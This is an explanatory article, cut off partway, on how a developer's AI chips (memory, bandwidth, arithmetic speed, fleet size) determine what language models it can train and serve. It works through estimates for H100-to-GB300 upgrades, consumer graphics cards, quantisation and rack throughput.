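# How an AI system's capability depends on its developer's hardware

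## What an AI system needs from its hardware

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they pass data through the model many times and a program adjusts the parameters slightly after each pass to improve the predictions. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Developers do both on AI chips, or GPUs, which perform many multiplications and additions at once. The memory, speed and number of these chips limit which models a developer can build and how much work those models can do, so new hardware can change the capabilities of its AI systems. One can estimate the size and timing of that change from a few measurable quantities.

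### What happens inside the chips

Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses, or the capacity to do it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the growth in AI computing in 2023, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind. A person doing one sum a second would need some 31 million years to do what the chip does in one second.

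Besides fast arithmetic, an AI system needs enough memory to hold its data and a fast connection from that memory to the chip's arithmetic units. Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, has 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 26 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory. The model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and for each token all 26 GB must move from memory to the arithmetic units. An H100's memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move along this path per second, is 3.35 TB/s, so moving the data takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, would take less than 0.03 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time, and doubling their speed would barely speed up the response.

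Operators spread the time spent reading parameters from memory across many users by having the chip answer them together. On an H100, reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic when the chip processes about 300 tokens per read. Training and reading a long prompt both process far more tokens than that at once. As a result, arithmetic speed mostly determines how fast a model trains, and memory bandwidth often determines how fast it writes.

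Each conversation also takes up its own memory. To choose the next token, the model uses results it has already calculated for all the earlier ones, and the KV cache stores these so the chip does not have to recalculate them each time. For Llama 2 13B and a text of 8,192 tokens, perhaps 6,000 English words, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the cache at 6.7 GB. Four such caches take up more memory than the model itself. Later designs have much smaller caches, but memory still limits how many people a chip can serve and how long their texts can be.

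Training needs even more memory. The same model might need 40 GB for its parameters (some of them in a longer number format), 100 GB for the running records used to adjust them, and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results. Together, these would fill the memory of 33 H100s.

Large models run on many chips, each holding a share of the parameters. Each chip calculates a partial result, and the chips exchange and add these results before the next step. The link between H100s in one server carries 900 GB/s, about a quarter of what each chip's own memory can deliver. When a model writes quickly, the messages between chips are small, and the delay in sending them matters more than their size. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, treats that delay as a crucial reason developers do not serve models much faster than they do.

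Because of this waiting, chips fall short of their peak. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. For example, an H100 that averages 400 trillion FLOP/s over a training run has a utilisation of about 40%.

### Three uses for the same chips

A developer uses its chips to do research, train models, and run those models for customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* counts all three uses in its estimates. Upgrading the chips affects each use differently.

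In training, more hardware lets a developer do more calculation in the same number of months. The developer can build a larger model, train on more data, or finish sooner. This does not improve the model already in service, so customers have to wait until the new training run ends to benefit.

Experiment compute is compute that researchers use to try out methods. A team might use 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a week to compare two training recipes on a small model. With better chips, it can run more of these comparisons, or run them closer to full size, where the results are more likely to hold. Released models benefit later and indirectly, through better methods. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

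A hardware upgrade improves inference immediately. The same model can generate text faster, serve more people, handle longer texts, or cost less per answer, and the operator chooses how to balance these gains.

Developers need not use the newest chips for all three. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes that the company trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper equipment.

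### Why a trained model answers the same on a faster chip

A faster chip does the same calculations in less time. Moving a model to new hardware doesn't change its parameters, which determine what it predicts for a given text. If a model running on an H100 lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it will still lack that knowledge on any later chip.

Rounding creates a small exception. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1. Different chips can divide up long sums in different ways, and the resulting difference occasionally changes which of two nearly tied words the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*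 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

To measure the effect on test scores, Yuan and colleagues gave four small models the same questions under twelve set-ups, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling played no part. The most affected model was one that reasons at length before it answers. In a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics contest and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. For models without long reasoning, the standard deviation stayed below 2 points on both tests. When the chips calculated in 32 bits, the variation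 almost disappeared. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites larger swings, of double-digit percentages between repeated runs of the same test.

Nine points is a lot for anyone who wants to compare two models on a short test. As a forecast of what an upgrade does, though, it amounts to noise. Rounding can tip a close choice towards the right word or the wrong one, and the faster chip has no advantage in that. Thinking Machines also attributes most of the variation that users notice to batch size, which changes with the load on the server. The answers therefore already wobble on hardware that nobody has replaced. (A developer may also decide to store the parameters in fewer bits when it changes chips. That alters the model itself, and the answers can change for that reason.)

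Faster chips raise an AI system's capability by doing more computation in the same time, both when the model runs and when it is trained. Nvidia's GB300, a successor of the H100, can move those 26 GB to its arithmetic units in a little over 3 milliseconds, while the H100 takes 8. In ten minutes, the model can then write more than twice as much reasoning, or attempt a problem twice instead of once, and the second attempt may succeed. Over months, a fleet of GB300s can train a model that an H100 fleet of the same size could not have finished.

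### The size of one developer's fleet

Developers use different chips, so comparing their hardware requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses computing capacity as the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the unit on peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100. A GB300 reaches about 5,000 trillion, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. The unit leaves out memory and bandwidth, which can be a serious omission for inference.

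OpenAI has disclosed more about its fleet than other developers have about theirs. Friar puts the fleet's capacity at 0.2 GW of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold in each period and the power that each type of server draws. The conversion is imprecise, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the end of 2025, but a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

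Power grew about 9.5-fold in those two years and computing capacity about 17-fold. Capacity grew faster because better chips raised the amount of calculation per gigawatt about 1.8-fold. Most of the growth came from installing more hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that even after this growth, OpenAI was using only around 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute.

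OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents the rest from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also rents nearly all of its hardware, in 2025 mainly from Amazon and Google. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own very large numbers of chips, but the laboratories get only some of them.

A developer that rents its hardware starts an upgrade by signing a contract. Friar describes commitments that OpenAI makes years in advance, with the flexibility to switch between providers and types of hardware. In January 2025, OpenAI promised to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and it reports in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it has already passed that target. The capacity it has secured is far larger than the 1.9 GW it had running at the end of 2025.

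### A swap of 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 GB300s. The old fleet is about as large as OpenAI's was at the end of 2023. The new one is equivalent to roughly 253,000 H100s, a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Per chip | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
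| Link to neighbouring chips | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2.0 |
| Chips on one fast link | 8 | 72 | 9.0 |
| Server power | 1,275 W | 1,944 W | 1.5 |

The power figures come from Epoch AI and most of the others from the makers' specifications, some of which need adjusting. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but the chip reaches this speed only if half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary models don't meet that condition, so the table gives half the listed speed, 989 trillion. For the GB300, Nvidia quotes totals for a rack of 72 chips, which have to be divided by 72, and the arithmetic speed then has to be halved for the same reason. The resulting speed agrees with the 2,500 trillion FLOP/s that SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, gives for the GB300's immediate predecessor, the GB200. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms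 that 16-bit speed did not change between the two, and counts 278 GB of the GB300's memory as usable.

Developers seldom swap their old chips for an equal number of new ones. OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts, so its old chips stay in use for years while new ones are added. Keeping the number at 100,000 is still useful because it separates the effect of better chips from the effect of more chips. Electricity costs still rise, because the servers' power draw increases from about 128 to 194 MW.

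To estimate what the swap does to capability, and when, take the following steps in order.

1. Work out which models fit on a given machine and how fast they run there, from its memory, bandwidth and links.
2. Multiply the number of chips by their peak FLOP/s, by utilisation and by time. This gives the training compute that the cluster delivers.
3. Convert training compute into capability. Methods matter here as well as chips. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that reaches the same capability with less training compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. Ten times the compute, with methods that need half as much, makes 20 times the effective compute. For capability itself, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
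4. Add what faster and cheaper running contributes. One measure of the result is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.
5. Allow for the time it takes to bring the new hardware into service.
6. Judge how far a shortage of experiment compute holds back research, because that decides how much the new chips speed up algorithmic progress.
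7. Find how quickly new chips replace old ones. A hardware generation is a family of chips that a maker launches together, such as Nvidia's Hopper (H100), Blackwell (GB200 and GB300) and Rubin. The refresh cycle is the time in which a new generation appears and takes over purchases or a developer's fleet. Blackwell went on sale around the end of 2024; a year later, in Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet, there were still three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, but the Blackwells did over 60% of the pair's computing. Price-performance, the peak computing performance that a dollar buys, has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.
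8. Set these results against the dates on which new generations are due, and forecast the pace of improvement from there.

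## Finding what a workstation or a server rack can run, and how fast

A machine's spec sheet and a model's size are enough for a first estimate of whether the machine can run the model, and how fast. The first check is whether the model fits in memory, because one that doesn't will either fail to load or run very slowly. The second is to divide the memory bandwidth by the number of bytes the chip reads for each token, which gives the highest speed at which the model can write for one person. Both checks apply to a graphics card in a desktop computer and to a rack of linked chips in a data centre.

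### Checking whether the model fits

The machine needs room for the parameters, the KV cache and the software that runs the model:

> memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + overhead

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Operators often save space by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the same model takes up about 35 GB.

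Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of memory for the company's top gaming card, so the model is 3 GB too large to fit, even before any memory is used for the conversation. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same generation, has 96 GB, according to Nvidia, so the model fits with about 60 GB to spare.

The KV cache's share of that memory depends on the model's design. A model calculates in successive stages, called layers, and stores a fixed set of numbers for each token in every layer. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers and stores 10,240 numbers in each, at two bytes per number, which comes to 0.8 MB per token, or 6.7 GB for 8,192 tokens. Newer designs store far less. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 77 times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, but it compresses the stored numbers and, in the set-up that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes,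 keeps them at one byte each, so its cache takes about 35 KB per token.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large a model fits on a gaming card. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter (4 bits is half a byte, and the format also stores some scaling factors), about 7 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB of overhead. On a 32 GB card, that leaves 23 GB for the parameters, enough for a model with about 40 billion. The previous top card, the RTX 4090, has 24 GB and can hold about 27 billion. These limits shrink as texts get longer. On the same assumptions, a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens needs around 16 GB of cache, which lowers the 32 GB card's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

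### Checking how fast it can write

For one user, the limit is

> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

The RTX PRO 6000 can read 1,792 GB per second from its memory. It has to read all of a dense model for each token, so a 35 GB model can't write more than about 51 tokens, or about 37 words, per second. Actual speeds are lower. The chip also reads the KV cache for each token, so 7 GB of cache lowers the limit to about 43 tokens per second, and real software never reaches the full bandwidth.

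More memory doesn't make up for low bandwidth. According to Nvidia, the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, has 128 GB of memory but a bandwidth of only 273 GB per second. The 70-billion-parameter model fits easily but generates at most 7.8 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but if the model reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers, the user waits at least 43 minutes, compared with six and a half on the workstation card.

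| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,790 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits | does not fit | at most 51 tokens/s | at most 7.8 tokens/s |
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | at most 450 tokens/s | at most 450 tokens/s | at most 68 tokens/s |

The DGX Spark runs a mixture-of-experts model much faster than a dense model of the same size. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. All the experts have to be in memory, but the chip reads only the active ones for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits it takes up around 18 GB and reads only about 1.5 GB per token, so its limit on the DGX Spark is about 180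 tokens per second, compared with 16 for a dense model of the same size. A developer writing for the Japanese company Classmethod (2026) measured 108.3 tokens per second on a DGX Spark. The test used speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens each time the chip reads the parameters, so the model would have been slower without it.

### Choosing the upgrade

The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 have almost the same bandwidth; TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists the 5090's as 1.79 TB/s. Replacing a 5090 with a PRO 6000 therefore doesn't make a model that already fitted write faster. It does allow a larger model, raising the limit from about 40 billion parameters to about 160 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions. Someone who only wants a 30-billion-parameter model to write faster needs more bandwidth, which means using a different card or spreading the model over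 two.

Arithmetic speed matters less to a single user than the advertising suggests. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in a standard version that draws up to 600 W and a Max-Q version that draws 300 W. It quotes 4,000 trillion operations per second for the standard card, and its data sheet for the Max-Q lists 3,511 trillion. Both cards have the same memory and bandwidth, so a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model faces the same limit of 51 tokens per second on either, at half the power on the Max-Q.

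The card's limited arithmetic speed matters when the model reads a prompt, because the chip then processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Nvidia's figure of 3,511 trillion operations per second is for 4-bit numbers and, like its H100 figure, has to be halved for an ordinary model, which leaves about 1,750 trillion at most. Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 2 × 70 billion × 8,000, or about 1.1 quadrillion, operations, which is about 0.6 seconds at that speed. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 20 seconds. A card with twice the FLOP/s would therefore save this user only about a third of a second. It would help much more with long documents that need only one-line answers, with many users at once, or with training.

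### What quantisation costs

On these formulas, halving the number of bits looks like a free upgrade. It halves the memory that the parameters need and doubles the speed limit. For the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Bits per parameter | Size of parameters | Fits in 32 GB | Fits in 96 GB | Speed limit at 1.79 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | no | no | – |
| 8 | 70 GB | no | yes | 26 tokens/s |
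| 4 | 35 GB | no | yes | 51 tokens/s |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | yes | yes | 102 tokens/s |

Quantisation makes parameters less precise by rounding each one to the nearest value available. An 8-bit number can take 256 different values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 2-bit number only four. The rounding errors add up as text passes through the model's layers. Quantisation formats reduce these errors by giving each small group of parameters its own scale and by keeping the most sensitive parts of the model in more bits.

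As a rule of thumb, quantising a model to 8 bits per parameter lowers its quality almost imperceptibly, 4 bits lowers it a little, and below about 3 bits the answers get worse quickly. The loss varies with the model and the task. Epoch AI treats 4 bits as typical for home use and warns that more extreme quantisation tends to reduce output quality significantly. A developer can also apply the rounding during training, so that the model learns parameter values that still work well when rounded.

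A user with a fixed amount of memory has to choose between a smaller model with more bits per parameter and a larger one with fewer. A 35-billion-parameter model at 8 bits and a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits take up the same memory and have the same maximum speed, but the larger model usually gives better answers. Moving up again to 140 billion parameters at 2 bits is much less likely to improve the answers.

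Short tests are a poor way to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is quantised. If a quantised copy scores three points lower than the original on a 30-problem contest, the difference is well within the rounding noise that Yuan and colleagues measured for a reasoning model, and the copy may be just as good. Testing both versions on several hundred questions similar to those the model will be used for is more informative.

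### Why training needs far more memory

To run a model, a machine needs one number per parameter. To train it, the machine needs several. A standard set-up uses Adam, a common procedure for adjusting parameters, and stores

- the parameter itself in 16 bits (2 bytes);
- its gradient, which tells the program in which direction to adjust it and how strongly (2 bytes);
- a second copy of the parameter in 32 bits, so that tiny adjustments don't vanish in rounding (4 bytes);
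- two running averages of past gradients and their squares, in 32 bits each (8 bytes).

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times as much as running the model at 4 bits. The total varies by set-up, and the figures for Llama 2 13B in the previous section work out at about 11 bytes. The intermediate results take up additional memory, though a developer can reduce this by processing less text at a time or by recalculating some of them when needed.

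Training all the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes each takes 1,120 GB, which requires 12 RTX PRO 6000 cards. One card has enough memory to train a model of at most 6 billion parameters this way, and four cards, the most that Nvidia suggests combining, have enough for at most 24 billion. Both limits leave out the memory needed for intermediate results.

Nvidia nevertheless advertises the card for fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model a little further on new material. A large model can only be partially fine-tuned on this card. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Frozen parameters need no gradients or running averages, and they can stay at 4 bits, so those of the 70-billion-parameter model take up 35 GB. Adding 1% as many new parameters takes another 700 million × 16 bytes, or 11 GB. The total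 of 46 GB leaves about half of a 96 GB card for intermediate results.

In this way, one person can teach a large model a company's document format, a writing style, or a narrow task for which good examples exist. The result still depends mostly on the original model, since the new parameters can change its behavior only to a limited extent. One card could not train a comparable model from scratch even with enough memory, because it performs far too few FLOP in a year.

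### A rack that serves hundreds of users

An operator serving many users cares about both the total number of tokens a machine produces and each user's speed. Epoch AI calculates both for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 Nvidia chips share fast links. The rack has 13.4 TB of memory, a combined bandwidth of 576 TB/s and a peak speed of 720 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 500 GB, so it fits easily in the rack's memory. In the main example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

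Serving a request has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 512 trillion operations, which take the rack 0.7 ms. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, brings this to about 1 ms per user. The rack also has to read all the parameters, which takes 0.9 ms, but it does this only once for the whole group. Prefill is therefore limited by the speed of arithmetic and takes about *B* milliseconds for a group of *B* users.

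In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another read of the parameters. A thousand reads take 868 ms in total, and the whole group of users shares them. Reading each user's KV cache adds about 0.5 ms over the thousand tokens. Decode for *B* users therefore takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, and memory bandwidth limits its speed.

Since prefill leaves much of the bandwidth idle and decode leaves much of the arithmetic idle, operators run them together. While the rack writes answers for one group, it reads the prompts of the next. This is chunked prefill. The time per group is then either the total arithmetic or the total data movement, whichever is longer:

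> time in ms = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B*

The two are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, an additional user costs little, because the rack has to read the parameters anyway. Above it, the arithmetic units are fully busy and each additional user makes everyone wait longer. The formula gives these speeds:

| Users in the group | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
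|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Going from one user to 870 multiplies the rack's output by 580 and costs each user a third of their speed. (The first row is too low, because with a single user the rack can skip the experts that no token needs.)

The crossover of 870 users is approximate. Epoch AI puts decode arithmetic at 0.3 ms per user in its derivation but uses 0.5 ms in the sum that leads to 870. With 0.3 ms, the crossover comes at about 1,090 users. The crossover also depends heavily on prompt length, since attention arithmetic grows with the square of the length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents, Epoch AI finds the crossover at 130 users.

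Speculative decoding raises the output further. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each accepted token saves the rack a full read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed for a given number of users and increases total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The method relies on idle arithmetic units, so it stops helping once they are busy.

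### From theory to measured speed

Taking all this into account, along with some attention work that overlaps less neatly, Epoch AI gives a theoretical maximum of 610,000 tokens per second in one passage and 640,000 in another. It then corrects the model against measurements from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on real chips. The benchmark's scripts and logs are public, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat a run, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

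Epoch AI used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The best match came from assuming that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and that each step takes an extra 5 ms. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend exchanging results. With these corrections, the rack delivers about 400,000 tokens per second.

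That figure is an extrapolation, because the fastest runs in the benchmark used far fewer than 72 chips. The uncorrected model overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, with smaller errors at high output. A rack's actual output is therefore likely to be a third lower than the simple formulas predict when the rack is full, and possibly much lower than that when it is nearly empty.

The corrections matter most for the speed each user gets. At 30% of peak bandwidth, reading 500 GB takes 2.9 ms, and the fixed delay brings each step to about 8 ms. Without speculative decoding, each user then gets at most about 130 tokens per second, compared with over 1,000 in the table above. More than half of each step is the fixed delay, which more bandwidth wouldn't shorten.

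### The two checks on H100s and GB300s

When the developer swaps its 100,000 H100s for GB300s, bandwidth and arithmetic speed both rise about 2.5-fold. For long conversations with a large model, the memory left for KV caches can grow by much more than that.

An H100 server has eight chips and 640 GB of memory. Kimi K2.6 fits, but its parameters take up 500 GB, leaving only 140 GB for KV caches, or 17.5 GB per chip. A GB300 rack has 72 chips and 20.7 TB of memory. It also needs only one copy of the parameters, which leaves about 280 GB per chip for caches, 16 times as much as the server. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB of cache, so the server has room for 31 such conversations and the rack for about 4,500. With 100,000 chips, the servers could hold about 390,000 of these conversations and the racks more than 6 million, not counting overhead.

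An operator can narrow this gap by spreading one copy of the model over several H100 servers, but the chips then have to exchange partial results over the slower links between servers. Memory also determines only how many conversations the rack can hold. Reading a new prompt of 128,000 tokens takes a lot of arithmetic, so reading 4,500 of them would take the rack a long time. The large memory is most useful when users or agents return to the same conversation many times, because the rack can reuse the stored cache instead of reading the whole conversation again.

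Inference capacity can therefore grow faster than the number of H100-equivalents. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

By contrast, moving from GB200 to GB300 would not noticeably change writing speed for a lone user, but it would let an operator with a full rack serve more people. Epoch AI lists the same bandwidth for both racks, with 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed on the GB300.

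### How soon one graphics card catches up with the frontier

Most people who run a model at home use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card trailed the best models of any kind. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, found the leading model within the limit at each date, and compared the trend in those models' scores with the trend at the frontier.

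The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, including these two, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025.

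The lag may be longer in everyday use. Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which is consistent with the longer lag on LM Arena. The comparison also assumes texts of 8,000 tokens. A coding agent that works through 25,000 tokens at a time leaves less memory for parameters, so its user must run a smaller model. However, small models' scores on LM Arena were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 at the frontier, so that gap was closing.

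Based on this finding, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the policy conclusion that whatever the leading models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This holds for what the benchmarks measure, but there is less evidence for long tasks, which need more memory as well as more skill.

As of late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of work on the subject, has no newer estimate for a single card, only newer figures for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. In October, it put their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Many of these models are far too large for a gaming card. Kimi K2.6 would need 16 RTX 5090s just to hold its parameters.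 Open-weight models that fit on one card are a subset of all open-weight models, so their lag can't be shorter on the same measure.

New hardware explains little of the progress on home machines. The RTX 5090 can fit a model about 50% larger than the RTX 4090 can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in May 2024 and still had 128 GB two years later. Over that period, the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only in a version that stores many of its parameters in 2 bits, so the copy on the laptop may be weaker than its score suggests. Even with a generous deduction for that, nearly all of the improvement came from better models.

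## Finding how much training a cluster delivers

The amount of training that a cluster delivers is the product of four numbers:

> training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

For the developer's 100,000 H100s, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, this gives

> 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

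With 100,000 GB300s, at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s each, the result is 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.5 times as much as with the H100s. The developer could instead use the GB300s to finish the H100s' 100 days of work in 40 days.

Both peak figures are half the speeds that Nvidia lists, because ordinary models can't reach the listed speeds. A developer that halved only the H100's listed speed would expect a fivefold gain from the GB300, and one that halved only the GB300's would expect a gain of 26%. The GB300's figure can be checked against its 4-bit speed, which Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sweeps MLPerf Training* gives as 15,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia puts the chip's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, which makes the 8-bit speed 5,000 trillion and the 16-bit speed half that, or 2,500 trillion.

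Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. The 40% used here is an assumption, and it cancels out of the comparison only if both fleets reach it. If the GB300s ran at 30% and the H100s at 40%, the gain would fall from 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold.

### Training in fewer bits

Chips multiply short numbers faster than long ones, so a developer can get more operations out of the same cluster by training in 8 or 4 bits. At 40% utilisation throughout, 100 days would deliver:

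| Arithmetic | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 GB300s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | not available | 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | – |

The last row is too optimistic. Some steps of training go wrong in 4 bits, so developers keep them in a longer format, which is slower. Suppose a GB300 does 80% of its operations in 4 bits and 20% in 16 bits. The 16-bit operations then take up 60% of the time, and the average peak speed is 7,500 trillion FLOP/s, half the 4-bit figure. Faster arithmetic also means a chip waits more often for its memory and for other chips, which lowers utilisation.

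A utilisation figure means little unless it comes with the number of bits used for the peak speed. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that its latest software trained DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GB300. That is 66% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 33% of its 8-bit peak. The lower percentage describes the run better, since Nvidia used 8-bit numbers even for attention, which developers of such models usually calculate in 16 bits. If 100,000 GB300s could all sustain the reported speed for 100 days, they would deliver 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 65% more than the 16-bit estimate.

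A count of operations also doesn't measure how useful each one is. Rounding can make a model learn less from the same text or make a run unstable, so a developer has to test for this on smaller models first. Nvidia says its 8-bit attention did not affect model quality. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* also cites a 550-billion-parameter model that the company pretrained in 4 bits, so the method works on at least one large model.

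### Why chips fall short of their peak

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (MLCommons, 2026). A standard training set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter, so training the model takes 10.7 TB of memory before counting intermediate results, enough to fill 135 H100s or 38 GB300s. Developers can split such a model and its training data across chips in four ways, and a large run usually combines several.

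In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups combine their gradients so that all copies get the same update. The groups exchange data relatively few times, but each exchange is large.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within each layer across several chips, which have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Because this exchange happens in every layer, developers try to keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips that share fast links.

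Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a different set of layers. Text passes from one stage to the next in small batches, so the later stages have nothing to do at the start of a step and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. With *p* equally fast stages and *m* small batches, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

> (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

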